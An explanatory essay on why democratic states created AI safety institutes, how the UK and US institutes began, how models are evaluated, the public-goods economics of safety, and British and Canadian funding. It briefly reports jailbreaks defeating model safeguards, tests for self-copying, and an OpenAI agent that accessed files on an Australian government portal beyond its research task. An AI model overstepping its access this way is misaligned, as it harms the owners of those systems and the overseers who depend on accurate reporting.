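# Why Democratic States Are Building AI Safety Institutes, and How the Institutes Spread and Coordinate

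## What an AI safety institute is and how the first ones began

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, researches their risks and advises the state. Britain and the United States announced the first two within a week of each other in the autumn of 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, ten other countries have similar organisations, including France and Japan.

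Official names vary, and both founding institutes have changed theirs. The British one ("the UK institute" for short) opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023), a company post that was later updated. The prefix in "US CAISI" distinguishes it from Canada's institute, which has the same initials.

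A handful of private companies build the most capable AI models. In early 2023, almost no one else knew what those models could do, and governments mostly had to take the companies' word for it. Governments created the institutes to try to find out for themselves. Unusually for public bodies, most of the institutes cannot order a company to do anything, including hand over its model.

### Frontier models and how testers examine them

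A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses much the same definition. The frontier moves as the technology improves, so a frontier model of 2023 is far from the frontier now. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry. These abilities come from training on very large amounts of data rather than being programmed one by one, and the developer discovers many of them only by trying the finished model. The declaration's signatories therefore worried that nobody fully understood what the models could do, or could easily predict it.

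An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Kore and Dhawan describe the usual kinds in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. Some are automated sets of tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to get a model to produce harmful output. Uplift studies measure how much more a person can achieve with the model's help, and agent evaluations test a model working on its own over many steps.

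To test hacking skill, for example, testers give a model a range of cybersecurity tasks, grade the tasks by the experience a human would need, and record the share the model completes. On apprentice-level tasks, the success rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, a summary of the UK institute's results. Running the same tests on many models over several years is more useful than a single score because it shows a rate of change.

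They can also answer questions that a minister might ask. The AI Security Institute has used cyber evaluations to compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. The recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. This gap is a rough estimate of how long a dangerous skill stays behind one company's controls before it is available to everybody.

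Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model by an outside body before its developer releases it. This lets the developer fix problems the testers find before release, which is the last chance to do so for an open-weight model because nobody can recall a published file. But the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, acknowledges that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities. The institute would therefore never declare a system "safe", and it would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

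### What sets an institute apart from its neighbours

Kore and Dhawan find that most institutes have state backing, technical staff and no direct regulatory power. The British founding paper fits this description closely. In it, the UK government called the new body "not a regulator" and gave it the work of evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. An institute with this kind of remit, called a non-regulatory mandate, can test and advise but cannot compel, fine or forbid.

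A regulator can do all of those. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts the institutes with the European Union's AI Office, which can demand information from model providers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act. The Office also has a safety unit that does similar work to an institute's. A standards body writes measurement methods and guidelines for a whole industry. An institute may help write them, but it also applies them to particular models and reports its findings to ministers. University laboratories may have equally good researchers, but they seldom have early access to the models and normally cannot use classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks to design tests.

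AI safety institutes most closely resemble private evaluators, which came first. Before the British government made it a partner in September 2023, the non-profit ARC Evals had tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems ahead of their release for the ability to copy themselves and adapt. A government institute adds access to classified information and accountability to ministers and parliament, but like a private evaluator, it needs companies' consent to access their models.

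Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe that the UK institute relies on the goodwill of the laboratories, and this weakness has had consequences. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until an American review, according to Politico reporting cited by Reuters in the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Telegraph reported a reversal on 11 October, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In the same month the British government tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) interprets the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If the clause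 becomes law, the British state will have a power that the institute's founders chose to do without.

### The British taskforce

In early 2023, British ministers lacked, first of all, people with expertise in AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. When the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth arrived in June to chair a new taskforce there, he found only one frontier AI researcher on the staff, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused a doctorate to join in April. Hogarth described this in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) as a lack of "state capacity", meaning the staff, skill and information a government itself needs to understand a problem and act on it.

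Ministers also lacked information. Few organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and most of that work was done by the companies that built them. The UK government acknowledged in the founding paper that nobody outside those companies could verify the results. Developers had no clear way to tell the state what they knew, and competition law and trade secrecy limited what they could tell each other.

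When UK ministers announced the taskforce's initial £100 million on 24 April 2023, they called it the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and modelled it on the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce. The money was to be spent on infrastructure for the models and on procurement for public services. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* is mostly about growth. It includes a forecast that broad adoption could triple the rate of national productivity growth, and a plan to build "sovereign" British capability. It presents safety largely as necessary for public trust, which adoption would depend on.

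By 7 September the body was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and its emphasis had shifted. Hogarth described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier. He argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or the companies would be "marking their own homework". He had recruited from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety non-profits, and his advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The team had more than 50 years of combined frontier experience, which Hogarth presented as a tenfold rise in state capacity in 11 weeks. That measure is generous because it counts the recruits' experience rather than the team's output, and the team's first technical results did not appear until the following May.

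Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the permanent institute on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that the only people testing the safety of AI were its developers, who were racing one another and did not always understand their own models. He said only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Yet he declined to rush into regulation, partly because he favoured innovation and partly because legislators could hardly write sensible rules for something they did not understand. He therefore wanted the state to learn about AI first. That order is reasonable, but each new model gives governments something else they do not understand, so the same argument can be used to keep delaying regulation.

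Sunak also said the £100 million was more than any other country had put into AI safety. In April, however, his government had earmarked the money for infrastructure and procurement, and he did not say how much had since gone to safety work.

### Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023

The summit brought together about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of that risk. The declaration did not require any of them to found an institute, and the closest it came was a line about developing "relevant public sector capability".

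On the second day, ten countries and the EU discussed testing with ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China was not on the list. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the outcome was that evaluators outside the companies should test frontier models before and after deployment, and that governments planned to invest in public testing capacity "depending on their circumstances". The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) uses stronger wording, stating that the same parties had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The wording in *Safety Testing* is closer to what they accepted, which was a shared intention with no deadline or penalty.

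In the testing statement, the governments recognised that they had a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries". They added that this did not diminish the duty of other governments to protect their own citizens from models used in those countries, and they planned to share results with them where they could do so safely and appropriately. The participants left open how these two responsibilities fit together, which is a crucial question for a British tester of American models.

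They also left harder proposals for later summits. Several participants thought the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some suggested that developers should sometimes have to prove a model safe before deploying it, and others wanted governments to start testing models during training.

### Two institutes in one week

The UK government launched its institute on 2 November, as the summit closed. The institute took over the taskforce's research team, chair and advisory board. The department kept the job of finding uses for AI in public services, so safety and promotion, which had been one project in April, were now handled by separate organisations. In the founding paper, the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided that the institute could show a continuing need. The institute also got priority access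 to the national AI supercomputers. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it had partnerships with its American counterpart and Singapore on its first day.

Vice President Kamala Harris had announced that counterpart a day earlier, on 1 November, during her visit to Britain and two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce, and this shaped its work. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) includes evaluations of dangerous capabilities among the institute's tasks, but also technical guidance for regulators writing rules on matters such as watermarks for AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination and privacy. The U.S. Department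 of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) likewise lists standards for safety, security and testing first.

The British government began with a team of researchers and then looked for things to test, while the American government added testing to the duties of a standards agency. Neither government gave its institute a founding statute, so a later government could redirect either body without asking its legislature. The British institute is a directorate of a ministry. The American one drew its first tasks from a presidential order, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, called those tasks her top priority in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, from February 2024.

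The UK institute grew quickly at first. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before deployment. By May it had more than 30 researchers, Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. It had also found that basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, defeated the safeguards of the public models it tried. It now has over 100 technical staff. Hogarth wanted a network of such institutes, and so did the U.S. government, which announced its own plan in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* as the next summit opened in Seoul.

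### Timeline

- 1–2 November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park; the United States announces its institute and Britain launches its own.
- May 2024: At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agree to form an international network.
- November 2024: The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) first meets, in San Francisco.
- 14 February 2025: The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
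- June 2025: The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI).
- December 2025: The Network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- 24 September 2026: Politico reports the White House request to hold new models back from British testers.
- 11 October 2026: The Telegraph reports that the Trump administration has reversed the request.
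- Mid-October 2026: The British government tables its clause on inspecting AI companies and testing their systems.

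## The case for AI safety as a public good

The main economic argument for spending public money on AI safety is that safety is a public good. One party can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because whoever pays for them gets only part of the benefit. The same problem arises between countries. If Britain writes and publishes a test for dangerous capabilities, the test also helps protect people in Brazil, whose government paid nothing for it.

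Economists call the two properties non-rivalry and non-excludability. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses them to sort goods into four kinds. A stable climate has both and is a public good, while a cross-border oil reserve has neither and is a private good. Fish in the ocean are a common good because it is hard to keep boats away from them, but every catch leaves fewer for others. A satellite network is a club good because members can share it without using it up, but the operator can exclude outsiders.

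### How much safety, and who pays

Suppose that a programme for testing frontier models costs 60 and is worth 10 to each of ten countries. It is worth 100 in total, so the countries would together gain 40 by running it. But no country will pay for it alone, because it would spend 60 to get 10.

If the countries split the cost equally, each pays 6 and comes out 4 ahead. But if one drops out, the other nine still gain by paying 6.67 each, and the dropout gets its benefit of 10 for nothing. Up to three countries can leave and the programme will still be worthwhile for the rest. Each country would like to be one of the three, and if too many try, the programme collapses. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from a good without helping to pay for it.

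The economist Paul Samuelson worked out how large such a programme should be in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954), building on 75 years of work by Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. A public good should grow until the sum of everyone's marginal benefit, meaning the benefit of one more unit, equals the marginal cost of that unit:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

The same rule covers private goods. In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the economist James Buchanan uses the example of bread. Nobody else values your loaf, so the sum is just your own benefit, and an ordinary market produces the right quantity. With a public good, the sum includes everybody's benefit, but each buyer still considers only their own.

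To illustrate the condition, suppose each further round of testing also costs 60 but is worth less than the one before, because the most useful tests come first. In the last two columns, a large country that values each round seven times as much replaces one of the ten countries.

| Round | Cost | Worth to each ordinary country | Sum for ten ordinary countries | Worth to the large country | Sum for one large and nine ordinary countries |
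|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 100 | 70 | 160 |
| 2 | 60 | 8 | 80 | 56 | 128 |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 60 | 42 | 96 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 40 | 28 | 64 |
| 5 | 60 | 2 | 20 | 14 | 32 |

Ten ordinary countries should stop at the third round, where their combined benefit has fallen to the cost, but acting separately they fund none. The large country pays the whole 60 for the first round and keeps a gain of 10, while the other nine get benefits worth 90 for free. It doesn't fund the second round, which is worth only 56 to it, so the group gets one round when it should have four. If any of the nine contributed 5, the large country would gain from funding the second round, but each would rather another country paid.

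Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, derived this pattern for military alliances, using two imaginary countries called Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Each would buy a certain amount of defence on its own. Once allied, each also benefits from the other's forces, so it has more defence than it would pay for and cuts back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total falls to what it would have bought alone. That is already more than Little Atlantis wanted, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. The result is less lopsided if countries spend part of their savings on more defence.

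Defence spending in NATO, the Western military alliance, loosely fitted the prediction that larger economies would spend a larger share of their national product. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%, but Portugal, with the second-smallest economy of the 14 members listed, spent the second-largest share, 7.7%.

In this theory, a "large" country is one that places a high absolute value on the good. Zeckhauser (2015) later explained that a player twice as big benefits twice as much, other things being equal. The theory would therefore predict that the United States pays the most for AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with Britain's early lead in funding. British ministers may have valued safety unusually highly, or expected something else in return. Either explanation can be made to fit the theory after the fact, so the theory is better at predicting a general shortfall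 than at explaining why a particular government pays.

Olson and Zeckhauser also expected free riding to fade in wartime, when a country spends any gain in income on defence. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces grew. A government that saw AI as a threat on the scale of war would presumably not wait for others to pay.

### When one country is enough and when every country counts

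In the example above, the countries' contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that contributions can combine in other ways. Suppose three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. Under the ordinary rule, they all enjoy the sum, 16. Under the weakest-link rule, they all get the minimum, 2, as they would if each were responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, they all get the maximum, 9, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and one success is enough.

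The rule affects how much people free ride. With a weakest link, a country that does less lowers the total for itself too, so it cannot rely on the others' contributions. With a best shot, everyone except the top contributor has wasted their money, so each has a reason to wait. Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall is milder than usual with a weakest link and worse with a best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) on people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

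The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?*, applied the same division to goods that benefit the whole world. Anomaly (2009) describes the examples in a review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*. One country could protect everyone from an asteroid by building a missile system to deflect it. Eradicating polio takes every country, since the disease can spread again from the last place that has it. Protecting the ozone layer depends on the combined effort of most countries. The Montreal Protocol succeeded at this partly because it imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only 38 rich countries and left more than 150 others able to free-ride. Anomaly adds that the chemicals damaging the ozone layer had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, so treaty design explains only part of the difference in results.

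AI Impacts (2016) suggested that the components of safe AI might each belong to a different one of Barrett's categories. Published test methods mostly follow the best-shot rule. One excellent test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is enough for every country that can run it, and ten mediocre tests can't replace it. Theory predicts the worst free riding in this category, but a single willing government can solve the problem. The UK institute's free release of its Inspect software shows that some governments are willing.

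Containing a dangerous model depends on the weakest link. If developers in nine countries keep the weights of such a model private and a developer in a tenth publishes them, people everywhere can download them. Hirshleifer's relatively hopeful result fits this case poorly because it assumes that the weakest contributor gains nothing from being weak. A developer that publishes its model gains users and prestige, and bears only a small part of any harm.

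Monitoring is closer to a sum. Each country that records AI-assisted cyberattacks or accidents adds to a common picture, and a gap in one country's records makes that picture less complete but not useless. Blomquist and colleagues instead place monitoring under the weakest link and assessment standards under the sum. Both classifications are defensible, depending on the task. Incident counts improve with every report, but a secret training project can go unnoticed in any country that isn't looking for one. Likewise, one good team can write a standard, but many governments have to adopt it, or developers may move to countries with lighter rules.

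### What others can withhold

Published methods fit the definition of a public good almost perfectly, but much of an institute's other work does not. A developer can let one government test its model before release and refuse another. A government can likewise share confidential findings with some countries and not others. It can also press its companies to restrict access, as the White House did in September 2026 when it asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers. Early access and confidential results are therefore closer to club goods. The testers' time and computing power are ordinary private goods, since an hour spent on one model cannot be spent on another.

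Access to the best AI models could become more exclusive. According to *Model access for third parties*, a 2026 online post, publicly available models will probably lag three to six months behind the best ones inside the companies. A government that could test only public models would be assessing the risks of models the companies had already surpassed.

A club's one clear advantage is that it can make members pay. But in the earlier example, if seven countries fund the first round of tests and lock out the other three, they eliminate 30 worth of benefit without saving anything, because letting three more governments read a report costs nothing. Where safety depends on the weakest link, members also harm themselves by withholding test methods from the countries whose developers need them most.

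The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* raises a related objection to a plan by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, and he hopes for universal participation in the longer term. The institute thinks the plan neglects what the nuclear age taught about international institutions. The plan makes more sense for chips than for safety methods, because chips are rival goods that add directly to an adversary's power, while a method for testing safeguards mostly makes an adversary's models less dangerous to everyone.

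Some safety methods carry risks. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes models safer often makes them more capable too. Better tools for seeing inside a model might help overseers and also help engineers build a stronger one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of general software for safety research, which could also speed up frontier development. Incident-response protocols and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capabilities. So are simple test protocols for evaluation, which reveal little, but some evaluations are harder to separate because they need sophisticated AI reasoning to run.

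*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, is more optimistic about the same problem. It argues that rivals should share certain safety advances because these offer little competitive edge and serve a common interest, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. That is true of the advances it describes, but someone still has to decide case by case which advances qualify, and a government that sees AI as a contest will tend to withhold any advance whose status is unclear.

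### What developers gain for themselves

Developers also capture some of the benefits of safety, and to that extent the market supplies it on its own. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot lowers each agency's costs but sometimes harms its reputation, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. More safety training makes such accidents rarer. In Tsoy's formula, a firm's unit cost is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the effective amount of safety data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for imperfect training, and β reflects how quickly the model learns.

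The supplier first chooses how much to spend on safety. It then bargains with each firm over fees, the firms add their own safety training, and they compete for customers. Tsoy finds that the firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower costs takes sales from its rivals and ignores their loss. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the gains from its spending.

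Competition can raise safety as well as lower it, and safety is most likely to fall short at the companies that build the models. But Tsoy considers only everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, which were the main reason for founding the institutes. A travel agency, for example, doesn't lose customers because the model behind its chatbot could help someone else design a weapon.

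According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review backed by 29 governments, private incentives weaken when harms are diffuse, delayed, hard to trace to their source, or borne by third parties. One of its examples is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victims bear costs that the company does not. Economists call such a cost an externality, and the state can make the company pay for it. A shortage of shared knowledge needs a different remedy, because the state cannot fine anyone for failing to invent a test that would have helped the whole world.

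A developer might also go ahead with a dangerous model only because it cannot tell how dangerous the model is. It would suffer in a catastrophe too, so it has a strong reason to avoid one. Better tests would reduce this ignorance, while a tax would do little about it. Evaluation has a stronger claim on public funds than many other kinds of safety spending because even well-intentioned companies can use the knowledge it produces.

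### Who makes the argument and who disputes it

The description of AI safety as a global public good spread in 2024. A Chinese report titled *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. In September, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice and called on the world to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* begins its account of the meeting with the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear weapons. Also in September 2024, a United Nations advisory body applied the term to scientific knowledge, standards and the capacity of institutions as well as technical safety.

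In 2025, Blomquist and colleagues, who include researchers in Oxford, Beijing and Shanghai, compared these texts and found that the term referred to different things, including safety protocols, scientific understanding and the ability to govern. They think the idea is useful but do not recommend a policy. They worry that calling safety everyone's responsibility could let the leading developers and states avoid accountability. Companies might also invest less if they had to share every advance while bearing the cost.

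*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) relies more heavily on the idea. It describes countries that benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would prefer to keep their own advantages. Such a country goes further than free riding on others' tests, because it gains from its rivals' restraint while racing ahead itself.

Officials now use the phrase more loosely. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the Estonian co-chair Rein Tammsaar called for "transforming artificial intelligence into a global public good", with safety by design, according to IT-Online. That is a call to spread the technology itself, which has little to do with the underfunding of safety. Language models do not fit the term neatly either. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) places them on a spectrum of publicness and distinguishes open-weight from closed models. An open-weight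 model is non-rival and non-excludable whether it is useful or dangerous, so those two properties alone don't make something worth supplying.

Anomaly criticises Barrett for a similar looseness. Barrett counts the protection of human rights as a global public good because abuses distress people elsewhere, and Anomaly replies that a government could then supply the good more cheaply by covering up massacres. The economic argument works only for outcomes that nearly everyone sees as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments, such as preventing an AI-assisted pandemic. Preserving "human agency", another candidate that Blomquist and colleagues discuss, is harder to defend as a public good because people disagree about what it requires.

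Critics have called global public goods in other fields unjust, and Blomquist and colleagues think AI safety is open to the same objection. A handful of countries build frontier models and would have the most influence over the rules. Poorer countries may fear that safety requirements will slow their access to the technology, as many feared that limits on emissions would slow their industrialisation. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share a goal but carry different burdens. Applied to AI, this principle would place most of the burden on the states and companies at the frontier, as the theory of alliances also predicts.

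### Whether the remedy has to be a state body

Underprovision is a reason for somebody to act, but not necessarily for the state to run its own laboratory. One alternative is liability law. If developers had to compensate victims, they would have a reason to prevent harm without the government telling them how. But a court needs a victim and a traceable cause, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies untraceable and delayed harms as the ones that companies neglect. Damages would also be of little use after a catastrophe, because no company could pay them. Even for ordinary accidents, Tsoy finds that making a model's supplier liable has a similar outcome to leaving the costs with the firms that use the model.

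*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) attributes the undersupply of safety research to its large up-front costs and to benefits that spill over to others, and treats public grants as essential. It also suggests that a law could require developers to buy insurance from a mutual, an insurer that they own jointly. They would then all be paying into a joint research venture, so none of them could free ride. However, companies and countries outside the scheme could still benefit from the research without contributing.

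Regulation can apply before any harm occurs. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, propose that developers release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment, although a strict one reduces profits and might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. Such rules need working tests and meaningful thresholds, so regulation increases the demand for evaluation research without providing it.

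A lighter rule would require each laboratory to publish a small version of its frontier model, on which outsiders could develop safety methods that carry over to the large one. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) bases this proposal on the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that private actors underinvest in ideas because others can copy them. The rule would cost laboratories little, but it depends on small models sharing the faults of large ones, and outsiders could not use them to study a dangerous capability that appears only at full size.

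Private assurance, in which companies pay independent firms to check their models, already has support among specialists. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that participants in an expert dialogue broadly agreed on the need for independent evaluation beyond the AI safety institutes. The 2026 post *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* points to cybersecurity, where costly breaches created a large commercial industry, and argues that AI policy could speed up the growth of a similar industry for AI safety. On this account, the market depends on legal and financial pressure, so private assurance needs the state to create demand for it. A firm that depends on developers' fees also has reason to judge their models leniently and to keep its best tests secret from competing evaluators.

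The case for a public body is therefore narrower than the phrase "public good" suggests. Public money is hardest to replace for methods that anyone can use, because neither liability nor private evaluation rewards inventors for giving them away, but a government could fund such methods through grants to universities and non-profits. Testing a particular company's model, by contrast, shows the developer what to fix, so a government could charge the developer for it, provided that the testers' budget did not depend on keeping the developer happy.

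## Why governments fund safety work while promoting AI

Britain and Canada both fund AI safety work within larger programmes to spread AI through their economies. Their ministers give four main reasons: to help the state understand the technology, to build enough public trust for people to use it, to gain some influence over models built abroad, and to protect against attack. Each of these benefits goes at least partly to the country that pays. This helps explain why a government would fund work that others can enjoy for free, even though the theory of public goods predicts that most governments will wait for someone else to pay.

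### What the two governments spend

On 7 April 2024 the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced C$2.4 billion for AI. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) listed C$2 billion for computing, C$200 million for start-ups and for adoption in sectors such as farming and health care, C$100 million to help smaller businesses use AI, and C$50 million to retrain workers. A new AI safety institute would get C$50 million, and the office that was to enforce a proposed AI law would get C$5.1 million. These items add up to C$2,405.1 million, so the institute's share was:

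50 ÷ 2,405.1 = 0.0208, or about 2.1%

The institute's budget covers five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The computing budget also covers five years, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Budget 2024*. Canada therefore planned to spend an average of C$10 million a year on the institute and C$400 million a year on computing.

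Britain gives its institute a larger share. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set aside more than £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the Keir Starmer government's programme for AI-led growth. The plan includes £240 million for the UK institute and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which is meant to help British companies become "national AI champions".

Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, has kept funding both safety work and AI growth. On 24 October 2026 his Chancellor, John Healey, announced the AI measures for a Budget due four days later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for the UK institute, £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence. It also promotes growth, with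 £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund to invest in British companies, and funding for chip design in Edinburgh and a training centre in Manchester. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) put the listed items at £621 million, two-thirds of it for the four security programmes.

Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the total had passed £700 million by Budget day. The additions included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

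| Package | Total for AI | For the safety institute | Period | Institute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, April 2024 | C$2.4 billion | C$50 million | Five years for the institute and for computing | 2.1% |
| UK, June 2025 | Over £2 billion | £240 million | To 2028–29 for day-to-day spending, 2029–30 for capital | Just under 12% |
| UK, 24 October 2026 | £621 million | £120 million | Not stated | 19% |
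| UK, 28 October 2026 (includes most of the row above) | Over £700 million | £120 million | Not stated | About 17% |

These shares depend heavily on what each government counts as AI spending. The 2025 review lists a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, costing up to £750 million, separately from the AI plan. Including it would reduce the UK institute's share to about 9%, still four times Canada's. The October 2026 figures exaggerate the change in British priorities because they cover only new measures, most of them for security. In March 2026 the previous Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had announced £500 million for AI start-ups (Learmouth, 2026, *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*), more than four times the institute's extra £120 million.

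### State capacity and the factory inspectors of 1833

At Imperial College London on 12 October 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that a government has to build expert institutions as well as pass laws (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan also praised the UK institute's technical experts.

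The institute has a good claim to expertise. Narayan told MPs that it had tested over 30 frontier models by December 2025 (Hansard, *AI Safety*, 2025). It is also much better staffed for its task than the inspectorate was, because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

The comparison fails on the law, because the UK institute has staff but no rules to enforce. In 1833, Parliament had already made rules for the inspectors to enforce, but Britain had too few people to apply them.

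Narayan had been reluctant to supply them. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the copyright claim overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without a licence, but this is generally a civil matter.

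Copyright is an even weaker safeguard against models trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator but dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

In the October speech, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". But he could only appeal to developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks (Carrillo, 2026, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*). The inspection clause that the government tabled later that month would bring Britain closer to the model of 1833.

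Expertise is also of limited use when a government depends on companies to report what their systems have done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health statistics accessed files on an Australian government portal, and OpenAI did not tell Australian officials until September. According to Carrillo, there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Testing the model before release might not have revealed this behaviour, and Australia could not have learned of the incident from such a test. Narayan himself has said that testing is not enough and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

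### Trust and adoption

Governments expect most of the economic benefit of AI to come from people using it. In her speech at the AI Adoption Summit, Chancellor Rachel Reeves said she wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. She cited an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth over the next decade, which could mean up to £140 billion of extra output by 2035. Britain will miss much of that gain if people are afraid of AI or businesses think it too risky.

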